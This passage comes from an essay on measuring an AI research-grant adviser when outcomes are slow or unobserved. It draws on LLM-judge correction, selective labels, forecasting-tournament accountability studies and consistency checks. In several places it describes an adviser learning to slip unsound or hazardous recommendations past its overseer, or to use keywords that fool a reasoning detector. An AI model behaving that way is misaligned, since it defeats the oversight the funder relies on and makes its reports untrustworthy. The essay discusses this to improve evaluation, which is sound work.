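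Arawjo shows how easily this could happen with written reasoning. In a simulation, a judge biased towards long answers compared two versions of a writing assistant, one of which was plainer and briefer. The judge's agreement with human ratings was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its scores showed no difference between the versions. After a correction based on 15 random human ratings of each version, the plainer one scored 1.43 points higher on a 25-point scale, close to the 1.5-point difference built into the simulation.

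### Small audits and new versions of the adviser

A tuned weight is guaranteed to do no worse than the audits alone only when there are many audits, because the foundation has to estimate the weight from the same few outcomes. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if scores and outcomes follow bell curves, the correlation between them must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audits, for the scores to help. With 200 audits the threshold is 0.07, but with the foundation's 20 outcomes a year it is 0.24, or 0.35 for a version of the method that splits the data to avoid bias. Twenty outcomes are too few to tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5, so the foundation would need some other reason to believe that its scores are good enough to help.

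*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get more from a small audit. The method uses the audited cases to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates, then looks for the success rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error. It cut the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when cases were analysed separately by the judge's confidence, and the gains were largest where labels were fewest.

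The foundation would also like to reuse an old audit for a new version of its adviser. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction, taken from disease screening, that sometimes allows this. It uses the share of sound cases that the overseer passes (94% in the table) and the share of unsound ones that it rejects (50%):

success rate = (pass rate + 50% − 1) / (94% + 50% − 1)

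For the old adviser, this method again gives 68%. If the overseer passes 85% of the new adviser's recommendations, the method gives 79%, whereas subtracting the old 12 points would give 73%. The 79% figure is right if a larger share of the new adviser's recommendations are sound and the overseer judges both sound and unsound ones as accurately as before.

Training the adviser on S could easily break that condition. Suppose the adviser has only learned to get more unsound recommendations past the overseer, which now rejects 34% of them instead of 50%. The adviser's true success rate is still 68%, but the formula reports an 11-point improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case in which sharing one audit between two language models gave a confident but wrong answer about which performed better. The judge was much worse at assessing one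 model's answers to biology questions than the other's. The foundation therefore needs a new random audit for every version of the adviser whose success it wants to measure.

More scores can't replace that audit, even when people know which bias to look for. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 sets of comparisons in which language models chose the better of two answers. A judge may choose elaborate answers because it is biased toward elaboration or because those answers are better, and the comparisons contained no information about which was true. Having 26 times as many comparisons did not help, but a few trusted labels did, as did showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content.

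### Outcomes only for approved projects

A laboratory can repeat an experiment whether or not the overseer approved of relying on it, but a foundation usually sees the outcome Y only for the projects it funds. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court can learn whether a defendant would fail to return to court only if the judge releases that person.

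Suppose the foundation funds 20 of 200 proposals and one succeeds. The other 180 might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the success rate for the full 200 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. Another century of the same kind of records would not narrow this range. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, narrows such ranges by explicitly assuming a limit on how far the odds of success can differ between observed and hidden cases that look alike on paper. If all the proposals look alike and the odds for funded and unfunded ones differ by at most a factor of three, between about 2% and 13% of the 200 would succeed. The factor of three has to come from outside knowledge, because the records contain no evidence about it.

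Analysts often assume that the factor is one, meaning that funded and unfunded projects with the same recorded features would succeed equally often. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the decision-maker may have known more than the record contains. A grant officer who lost confidence in a research team after meeting it may have had a good reason that was never recorded.

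In an analysis of 390,644 loan applications, Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the worst 5% of their predictions. Two of the three pairwise rankings reversed when he moved from issued loans to estimates for all applicants, including those whose outcomes were unknown. The evidence for the reversal is weak, because the lender had issued no loans to the 46% of applicants with low recorded credit scores, so he had to extrapolate. But the ranking based only on issued loans depended on the same unknown outcomes, and the lender could not have seen this from the ranking itself.

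The most reliable remedy is to fund a few randomly chosen rejected proposals. If the foundation used 2 of its 20 grants a year for this, it would have 20 such projects after ten years and would know their results ten years after that. If the true success rate were 5%, its estimate of that rate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The foundation would learn only whether it was rejecting large numbers of excellent projects.

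*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a cheaper remedy that uses differences between decision-makers. If the foundation assigns proposals to panels at random, a lenient panel will fund some projects that a strict one would have turned down, and those projects' results will show what the strict panel missed. This method provides no information about projects that even the most lenient panel rejects.

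Some hidden outcomes already exist, for instance when another funder supported a project that the foundation rejected. Mansouri took loans with known results, hid some of the results, and compared ways of choosing which to recover. Recovering about 16% of the hidden results removed 16% of the remaining uncertainty about one model's largest errors when they were chosen at random, and 61% when they were chosen for how much they mattered to that estimate. The method can't recover the outcome of a project that nobody funded.

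*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* explains that randomly splitting decisions between two systems in live use can still reveal the difference between them. The same data give only upper and lower limits on the performance of a system that nobody has used.

### Checks only on suspicious cases

A foundation with a limited budget may focus its audits on the cases that worry its overseer most, but it then needs to weight the results by the share of each group it audited. In the earlier example, suppose it repeats the experiments behind all 2,000 rejected recommendations but only 80 of the 8,000 that the overseer passed. It finds 1,600 failures among the rejected ones and 16 among the passed ones. Each audited pass represents 100 passed recommendations, so the overseer missed about 1,600 failures and caught only about half of the total. Pooling the results without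 weighting them would suggest that it caught 99%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a definitive test only after a suspicious screening result, so they seldom discover disease the screening missed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a label based on the final diagnosis exists only for patients who had the definitive test. It also gives an example in which every outcome observed after a system is deployed is a success, whatever would have happened to the cases the system turned away.

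The remedy is to give every case a known chance of an audit and to weight each audited case by one over that chance. If A = 1 for an audited case and π is its chance of an audit, the corrected estimate is:

estimated success rate = average over all cases of [S + (A/π) × (Y − S)]

The foundation can then still audit suspicious cases more often. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, developed a way to choose each case's chance of being audited. When they used it to compare how common enlarged hearts were in older and younger patients, each label was worth nearly three chosen at random and used without predictions. The gain can exceed the factor-of-two limit because that limit covers only audits that give every case the same chance.

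Weighting can't correct for a category of cases with no chance of an audit, and a very small chance makes the estimate unstable. With an audit chance of 1%, the 16 failures among the passed recommendations could easily have been 9 or 23, so the overseer's true catch rate might be anywhere from about 41% to 64%. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that targeted audits lose precision when the measure of uncertainty is poor. The foundation most needs to find the cases in which the overseer is confidently wrong, but those cases get the fewest audits. Setting a minimum audit chance for every case limits this problem but spends more of the budget on cases that look fine.

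### Outcomes that arrive early

Even if the foundation follows every project, its first results will come from the quicker ones. Suppose half its projects finish within two years and 40% of them succeed, while the other half take eight years and 10% succeed. After two years the foundation sees a success rate of 40%, although the rate across all projects is 25%. An overseer that favoured quick projects would seem to have good judgement.

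Counting only projects whose ten years are up, as in a hindsight test, removes this bias but ignores what the foundation knows about newer ones. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients join a study at different times, uses that information by estimating the chance of success for each year separately. Suppose 10 of 100 projects succeed in their first year. Of the remaining 90, only 45 are old enough to have finished a second year, and 9 of those succeeded in it. The estimated chance of success within two years is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%, although only 19 of the 100 have succeeded so far.

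This assumes that the newer projects will do as well in their second year as the older ones did. The assumption fails if the foundation has retrained its adviser in between and the new version picks a different kind of project. The method also can't estimate success in the tenth year until some projects have run for ten years.

### Failures too rare to appear

A sample of 200 is hopeless for some of the outcomes that matter most. Suppose the foundation wants to know how often its adviser recommends an experiment that causes a serious laboratory accident. If the chance of an accident is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

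95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 200 clean audits, the accident rate could still be 1.5%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the foundation would need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them had an accident. The hundred dams in an earlier example would take three centuries to accumulate 30,000 dam-years.

The trials also have to be independent. Xu and colleagues tested a rule for deciding when to correct a judge's bias, and it never wrongly recommended a correction in 6,000 decisions. If these decisions had been independent, the upper limit on its rate of wrong recommendations would have been 0.05%. They reported a limit of 6%, about what 50 independent trials would support, presumably because many of the decisions reused the same data. Thousands of runs of one AI adviser on similar proposals could likewise repeat the same mistake, and so provide only as much evidence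 as a far smaller number of independent trials.

Sometimes exposure does become large enough. Human drivers in cities have an injury crash every few hundred thousand miles, so a driverless fleet can build up a useful record within a few years. By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. In a study for the company that year, Kusano and colleagues found significantly fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, including 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries. Deaths are rarer, so comparing death rates takes much more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was below that of American drivers. This is the 3/n rule applied to about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo also changes its software over time,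 so its mileage covers a series of related systems, not just the latest one.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a much harder case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Some aircraft software had to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that someone with no strong prior evidence who sees a program run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of seeing it run that long again, so a year without failure is little reason to expect a thousand more.

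Certifiers had often relied instead on checking whether the engineers had followed good practice in design, review and testing. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this could justify such extreme claims. Good practice probably helps, but there was little evidence about how much a given practice improves reliability, and nobody could collect that evidence at failure rates too low to measure. The foundation has the same problem if it wants to infer from high step scores that its adviser will almost never cause a disaster. Careful reasoning may make a disaster less likely, but the foundation has no data on how much less.

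### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they can reveal a danger early. If a safety officer stops 30 hazardous experiments among 3,000 recommendations, the foundation learns that its adviser proposes one about 1% of the time, and it can study what went wrong. But near misses alone don't lower the upper limit on the accident rate. Even if those 30 were the only hazards and the officer caught them all, the officer's true miss rate could still be as high as 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying this by the 1% hazard rate gives an accident rate of up to 0.1%, the same limit that the 3/n rule gives for 3,000 recommendations with no accident.

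To do better, the foundation has to test the officer separately, for example by planting 300 hazardous proposals among the real ones. If the officer caught all 300, the miss rate would be at most about 1%, and the accident rate would be at most about 1 in 10,000. The foundation would need 3,300 cases to reach roughly the limit that otherwise takes 30,000.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found hot-gas damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several flights. Because those flights had all returned safely, managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The number of reported near misses can also fall even if the adviser hasn't improved, since staff may have stopped reporting them or the adviser's errors may have become harder to notice.

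The calculation with planted hazards assumes that the officer would catch real ones equally often. Planted hazards are ones that somebody at the foundation could think of. If the foundation also rewards its adviser for getting proposals past the officer, training will favour proposals with hazards that the officer doesn't recognise, and the miss rate for real hazards could be far above 1%.

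## Do people judged to reason well also forecast and decide well?

While the foundation waits for outcomes of its own, it can learn from forecasting tournaments and intelligence agencies, which have tried to improve how people reason. Researchers have compared that reasoning with known answers, in some cases for hundreds of questions.

### What one result reveals about one decision

Suppose half the adviser's recommendations are well reasoned, and good reasoning doubles a project's chance of success from 4% to 8%. If a project fails, the chance that its recommendation was well reasoned drops only from 50% to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.96), or about 49%. A success would raise it to 67%, but few projects succeed. The foundation would need results from about 550 recommendations of each kind, or 55 years of grants, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in success rates at the usual 5% significance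 level.

People judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions. In one, a physician chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The researchers questioned eight of the students afterwards, and seven said that outcomes should not have counted. A preregistered replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias.

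Outcome bias is a good argument for having the panel score recommendations before anyone knows the results. But the students could judge the physician's thinking without the outcome only because the questionnaire stated the risk. Nobody can tell the panel a project's true chance of success, and the panel must also judge the adviser's estimate of one in five. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when the decision-maker knows things the evaluator doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive.

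They also point out that the outcomes of a series of similar decisions can correct beliefs about probabilities, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck reveals what is in it. If 30% of such patients turned out to die from the operation, the physician would have relied on a wrong probability, however careful the reasoning looked. Someone who calls a decision good despite its result is therefore predicting that decisions made this way will do well on average, and testing that prediction requires many results.

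### Answering for reasoning or for results

Psychologists have studied a choice similar to that between process-based and outcome-based oversight. People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a judgement, while those under outcome accountability expect to answer only for whether it was right.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. People were most likely to think hard and self-critically if they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and about how people reached their opinions, and if people didn't know the audience's own views. Training on step scores undermines the last condition, because the adviser receives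 many scores and can learn from them what the panel likes.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately. It had no such advantage on complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Choosing research projects is more like the complex tasks, since an excellent team adds little to a project whose central idea is wrong.

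Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used problems with known answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran one for ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers trained everyone in good forecasting practice for 90 minutes, then randomly assigned each person to be marked on accuracy, on reasoning, or equally on both.

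The mark for reasoning resembled a step score. For half of it, other trained forecasters rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the training, without seeing the writer's name or probability. Each justification had about 11 raters on average. The other half measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. Participants knew roughly how the researchers calculated this half but not which habits counted.

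The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always gives 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| What the researchers marked | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a justification that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
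| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group graded on reasoning was the least accurate and the most persuasive. Its accuracy gap widened over the season. Among individual forecasters, the gap was smaller and appeared only on later questions.

In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate, and the relation was equally strong in each. But the people with the greatest incentive to use these practices did worst. Similarly, in the earlier invented example, scores still predicted success after training on them had made the adviser worse.

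Marking people on their reasoning did help those who read their justifications. When readers changed their forecasts after reading a justification, they improved them 85% of the time, so more persuasive justifications helped more readers. But each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. Process accountability may also be better than none. An unaccountable group had a Brier score of 0.411, but the researchers had recruited that group separately and given it no training.

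Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have changed the result. The tournament also suited learning from outcomes, because people marked on accuracy received new scores about three times a month. The foundation can't give its adviser similar feedback on ten-year grants, so the result doesn't show that rewarding outcomes would work better there. The result is still worrying for the foundation, because the researchers had three years of evidence for their measures of good reasoning, far more than the foundation has, and rewarding people on those measures still produced worse forecasts than rewarding accuracy.

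### Which features of reasoning go with accuracy?

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to look for signs of good reasoning in forecasters' written explanations.

One sign was the use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one forecaster speculated about how its leader behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last launch of that kind had been two years earlier, which is a better starting point for estimating a probability. The other main sign was dialectical complexity, or how much the writer weighs opposing views. The researchers distinguished this from piling up reasons for one side, which they associated with writing "moreover" rather than "however".

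The first sample was 27,507 explanations by 485 online workers, on questions that stayed open for 97 days on average. The correlation with accuracy was 0.20 for weighing opposing views, 0.18 for using comparison classes and 0.12 for length alone. In the Good Judgment Project, a team in an earlier IARPA tournament, the correlations for the first two signs were 0.28 and 0.32. The relations for these two signs are real but modest, accounting for 3% to 10% of the differences in accuracy. Some other signs were less reliable. Tentative words such as "perhaps" correlated with accuracy among the online workers but not in the Good Judgment Project.

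The correlations compare people by their averages over many questions. Forecasters who usually write this way are usually more accurate, perhaps because they are more able or work harder. This does not show that a forecaster's better-argued forecasts are more accurate than their others, which is closer to what the foundation needs to know about its adviser.

Training provides better evidence that reasoning itself matters, because the Good Judgment Project assigned it at random. In 2016 Chang, Tetlock and two colleagues reported that less than an hour of training had improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. The training taught people to look for comparison classes, average several estimates and avoid common biases. In the accountability experiment, however, the average forecast of a trained group was no better than an untrained group's (0.277 against 0.269), possibly because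 averaging already removes many of the errors that training reduces.

The table gives the estimated effects of several changes in how people worked in the Good Judgment Project, on both their accuracy and their explanations. Superforecasters were the best performers from earlier years, whom the organisers put together in teams.

| Difference in how people worked | Accuracy (standard deviations) | Length (words) | Weighing opposing views (1–7 scale) | Comparison classes (0–1 scale) |
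|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process accountability | +0.04 | +21 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Training | +0.09 | +16 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Working in a team | +0.18 | +9 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Being a superforecaster | +0.23 | +26 | +0.09 | +0.02 |

Use of comparison classes best predicted which people in the project were accurate, but it can't be used to rank these four changes, because all four raised it by the same amount while the gains in accuracy ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. Increases in weighing opposing views matched the gains in accuracy almost exactly. This is the closest result in human forecasting to a training-level association, but it rests on four rounded figures, one of which describes people the organisers had selected for accuracy. The organisers also didn't specifically reward anyone for weighing opposing views, and the relation might not hold if they did.

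The small gain from process accountability seems to come from people who were also marked on accuracy. Among trained forecasters working alone, average accuracy was 0.00 for those marked only on reasoning and 0.01 for those marked only on results. In teams, it was 0.18 for those marked only on reasoning and 0.21 for those marked only on results. The people marked on reasoning wrote 16 to 20 more words per explanation.

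### A respected procedure that did not help

Intelligence agencies have gone further than tournaments in prescribing how analysts should reason. After the attacks of September 2001 and the failure to find the expected weapons in Iraq, American law required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. It works roughly like this:

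1. List the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side.
2. Rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2.
3. Set aside evidence that does not help distinguish between the explanations.
4. Add up only the negative ratings, and prefer the explanation with the fewest points against it.

Ignoring the positive ratings can lead to odd conclusions, even though the procedure looks careful. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, giving ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Explanation B has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher because it has one point against it and A has two. An American government manual called the procedure "highly effective" without citing evidence.

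*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on 50 British analysts. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had just learned the method and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. Those who used the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

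Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, helped far more, cutting the error by 61%. The foundation might similarly gain more from averaging several independent estimates of a project's chances than from requiring its adviser to fill in a table.

The analysts may not have applied the technique properly. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. A test on one artificial problem also can't show whether the technique helps in real investigations, where much of the difficulty is thinking of the right explanations. But agencies had adopted it because it seemed sensible, and an overseer might, for the same reason, give an AI system high marks for using it.

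### Forecasts over decades

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts that look as far ahead as Open Philanthropy's. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a study of such forecasts that the foundation commissioned, but the study's results were hard to learn from. One obstacle is that old forecasts are often too vague to score.

The best test so far is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked a total of 47 forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which borders would change. They chose slow-changing topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

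Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. (These scores run from 0, the best, to 1, and always answering 50% would earn 0.25.) When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

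Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders. Forecasters could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones after 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers' reply to commentators, compares pairs of countries in which one became a nuclear power and the other didn't. Specialists gave the first country a higher 25-year probability in 97% of pairs, and the other forecasters did so in 89%. Specialists' advantage on this measure grew as the period lengthened.

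The result is encouraging, but only three countries in the study, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues write that all earlier evidence of long-range skill in geopolitics was anecdotal, and that their own questions were easy and came from a calm period.

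Their forecasts about nuclear weapons show that a single outcome can determine which group scores better. In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, even though their reasoning would have been the same.

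The study also measured expertise rather than the quality of written arguments. It could check only one feature of reasoning, whether forecasters combined annual risks correctly over longer periods. For example, a 1% annual risk becomes 63% over a century if the years are independent. The researchers suggest that proliferation specialists came closer to the correct totals, which would link sound reasoning to accuracy over 25 years. But when they tested this, they found no statistically significant difference between specialists and others.

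### Would rewarding good reasoning keep the relation?

The foundation has some reason to value the use of comparison classes and serious attention to opposing views, because both were associated with accuracy in two sets of tournaments. But the tournament questions mostly closed within a year. Nobody has shown that either feature predicts success over ten years or in research projects.

It has less reason to reward the adviser for showing these features. The software that Karvetski and colleagues used to detect comparison classes relied on words such as "average", "last" and "year", which an adviser could learn to include without consulting any past cases. A human panel would be harder to fool, but training on step scores would put much more pressure on its judgement than the accountability experiment did. In that experiment, human raters supplied half the reasoning mark, and forecasters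 received feedback only once a month.

In that experiment, individual forecasters marked on both reasoning and accuracy were about as accurate as those marked only on accuracy, and their justifications were more persuasive. The foundation could repeat the comparison with three copies of its adviser, using questions that resolve within months. It would reward one copy for the panel's marks, one for correct forecasts and one for both, then test all three on new questions. Chang and colleagues detected the difference between their groups with only 135 questions, so the foundation could learn within about a year whether the copy with the highest marks also made the worst forecasts.

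## How can reasoning be checked if the outcome will never be known?

The foundation will never learn how most rejected proposals would have turned out, but it can test the adviser's reasons for rejecting them. It can compare the adviser's answers with one another, with other people's answers, or with facts already available.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose the adviser makes three estimates about a proposal:

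- There is a 40% chance that another laboratory will reproduce the project's main finding.
- If one does, there is a 50% chance that other researchers will come to rely on the finding.
- There is a 30% chance that both will happen.

The chance of both must be 40% × 50% = 20%, so at least one estimate is wrong. The foundation can tell this without funding the project, but it can't tell which estimate to correct. The adviser could remove the contradiction by lowering the last figure to 20%, even if the true chance is 2%.

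Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in decisions that people can't easily grade. They found a chess program that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which a record cannot do. An AI system making bail decisions granted one defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

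Some contradictions are worse than others, and betting offers a way to measure them. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, someone can sell the forecaster a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored contradictions by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a simulated market. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is:

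guaranteed profit = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the same gap counts for more when a forecaster claims to be nearly certain.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such rules to forecasters built from eight language models, then compared the contradictions with the forecasters' Brier scores once the answers were known. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles.

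| Rule | Correlation with forecasting error, website questions | Correlation with forecasting error, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of two events equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How closely models followed the rule about two events, which the adviser broke in the example, correlated strongly with their accuracy on both sets. This is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on a standard set of college exam questions correlated with their forecasting error at only 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency with this rule was a better guide to forecasting accuracy than exam performance. These correlations, like those for human forecasters' explanations, compare whole forecasters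 rather than single answers. All the questions resolved within a few months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will test the relation over a longer period.

They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program gave a model several linked questions and adjusted the answers to reduce contradictions. The forecasts broke the chosen rule less often, but they did not reliably become more accurate or follow the other rules better. The foundation could therefore use contradictions to find recommendations to recheck. It should be wary of rewarding the adviser for avoiding them, because an adviser that answered 50% to every question would never contradict itself about an event and its opposite.

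### Predicting what other experts will say

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters more the closer their estimates are to the median forecast of another skilled group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this first on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be offered prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lot.

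People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate (median error score −0.52, where lower is better) as those who tried to be right (−0.53), and both groups beat the people whose prizes depended on luck (−0.34). On another measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, those who tried to be right did slightly better. However, the superforecasters in the study were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so the experiment shows that people forecast well when they try to match a panel that is trying to be right. If nobody will ever know the truth, each panel can only try to match another panel.

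Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful research, and in each case none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. The researchers rule out the answers that take less effort by assuming that everyone knows at least one forecaster will do the careful research, and that everyone who does it will expect the others to reach the same answer. But careful forecasters can all make the same mistake, and they would then win the prize with a wrong answer.

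The method also discourages anyone from using information that the other group lacks. If each of 50 people in that group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. With a panel of five, the chance is 59%. If the panel missed a flaw in a proposal, a grant officer who knew about the flaw would do better to ignore it.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that nobody can answer directly. Two teams, each of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records, estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. There is less support for the teams' top single policy,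 a three-week stay-at-home order, although the version they considered was stricter than most real ones. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the method to judge explanations as well as forecasts. The foundation could pay each panel member for predicting how a separate panel would score the adviser's reasoning. This would show whether the scores depend on who is on the panel, but not whether high-scoring reasoning leads to better projects.

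### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share giving the answer / predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is zero for someone who predicts the actual shares exactly and negative for everyone else.

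Suppose 100 grant officers say whether a proposal's central idea is sound. They all predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. The first part of the score is log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for those who said yes and log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 for those who said no. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted.

This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An officer who thinks the idea is sound will expect more colleagues to agree than an officer who doesn't. The first officer should therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, and gets the best expected score by answering "yes". The argument assumes that there are many respondents and that they start with the same beliefs about how opinions might divide, learn something about others from their own opinion, and expect the others to be honest. The scoring seems to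 work on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which the researchers had invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

But an honest answer can be wrong, and the scoring can't detect this. If all 100 officers give the same answer and predicted that they would, everyone scores zero, whether they are right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a group whose members all report the opposite of what they believe can earn the same scores as an honest group.

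*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the score as a training reward to stop a small language model from changing its answers to please the user. For each true-or-false question, the model wrote 64 responses, which took the place of Prelec's respondents. Without an answer key, training cut the share of answers that changed under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. These results come from one training run and 100 test questions, most of which the model could already answer. In two other runs, the responses became unanimous, so they all earned the same reward and training could not correct them.

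### Using one answer to predict another

Peer prediction is the wider family of methods to which the truth serum belongs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had one language model predict another's answer, before and after reading the answer they wanted to score:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

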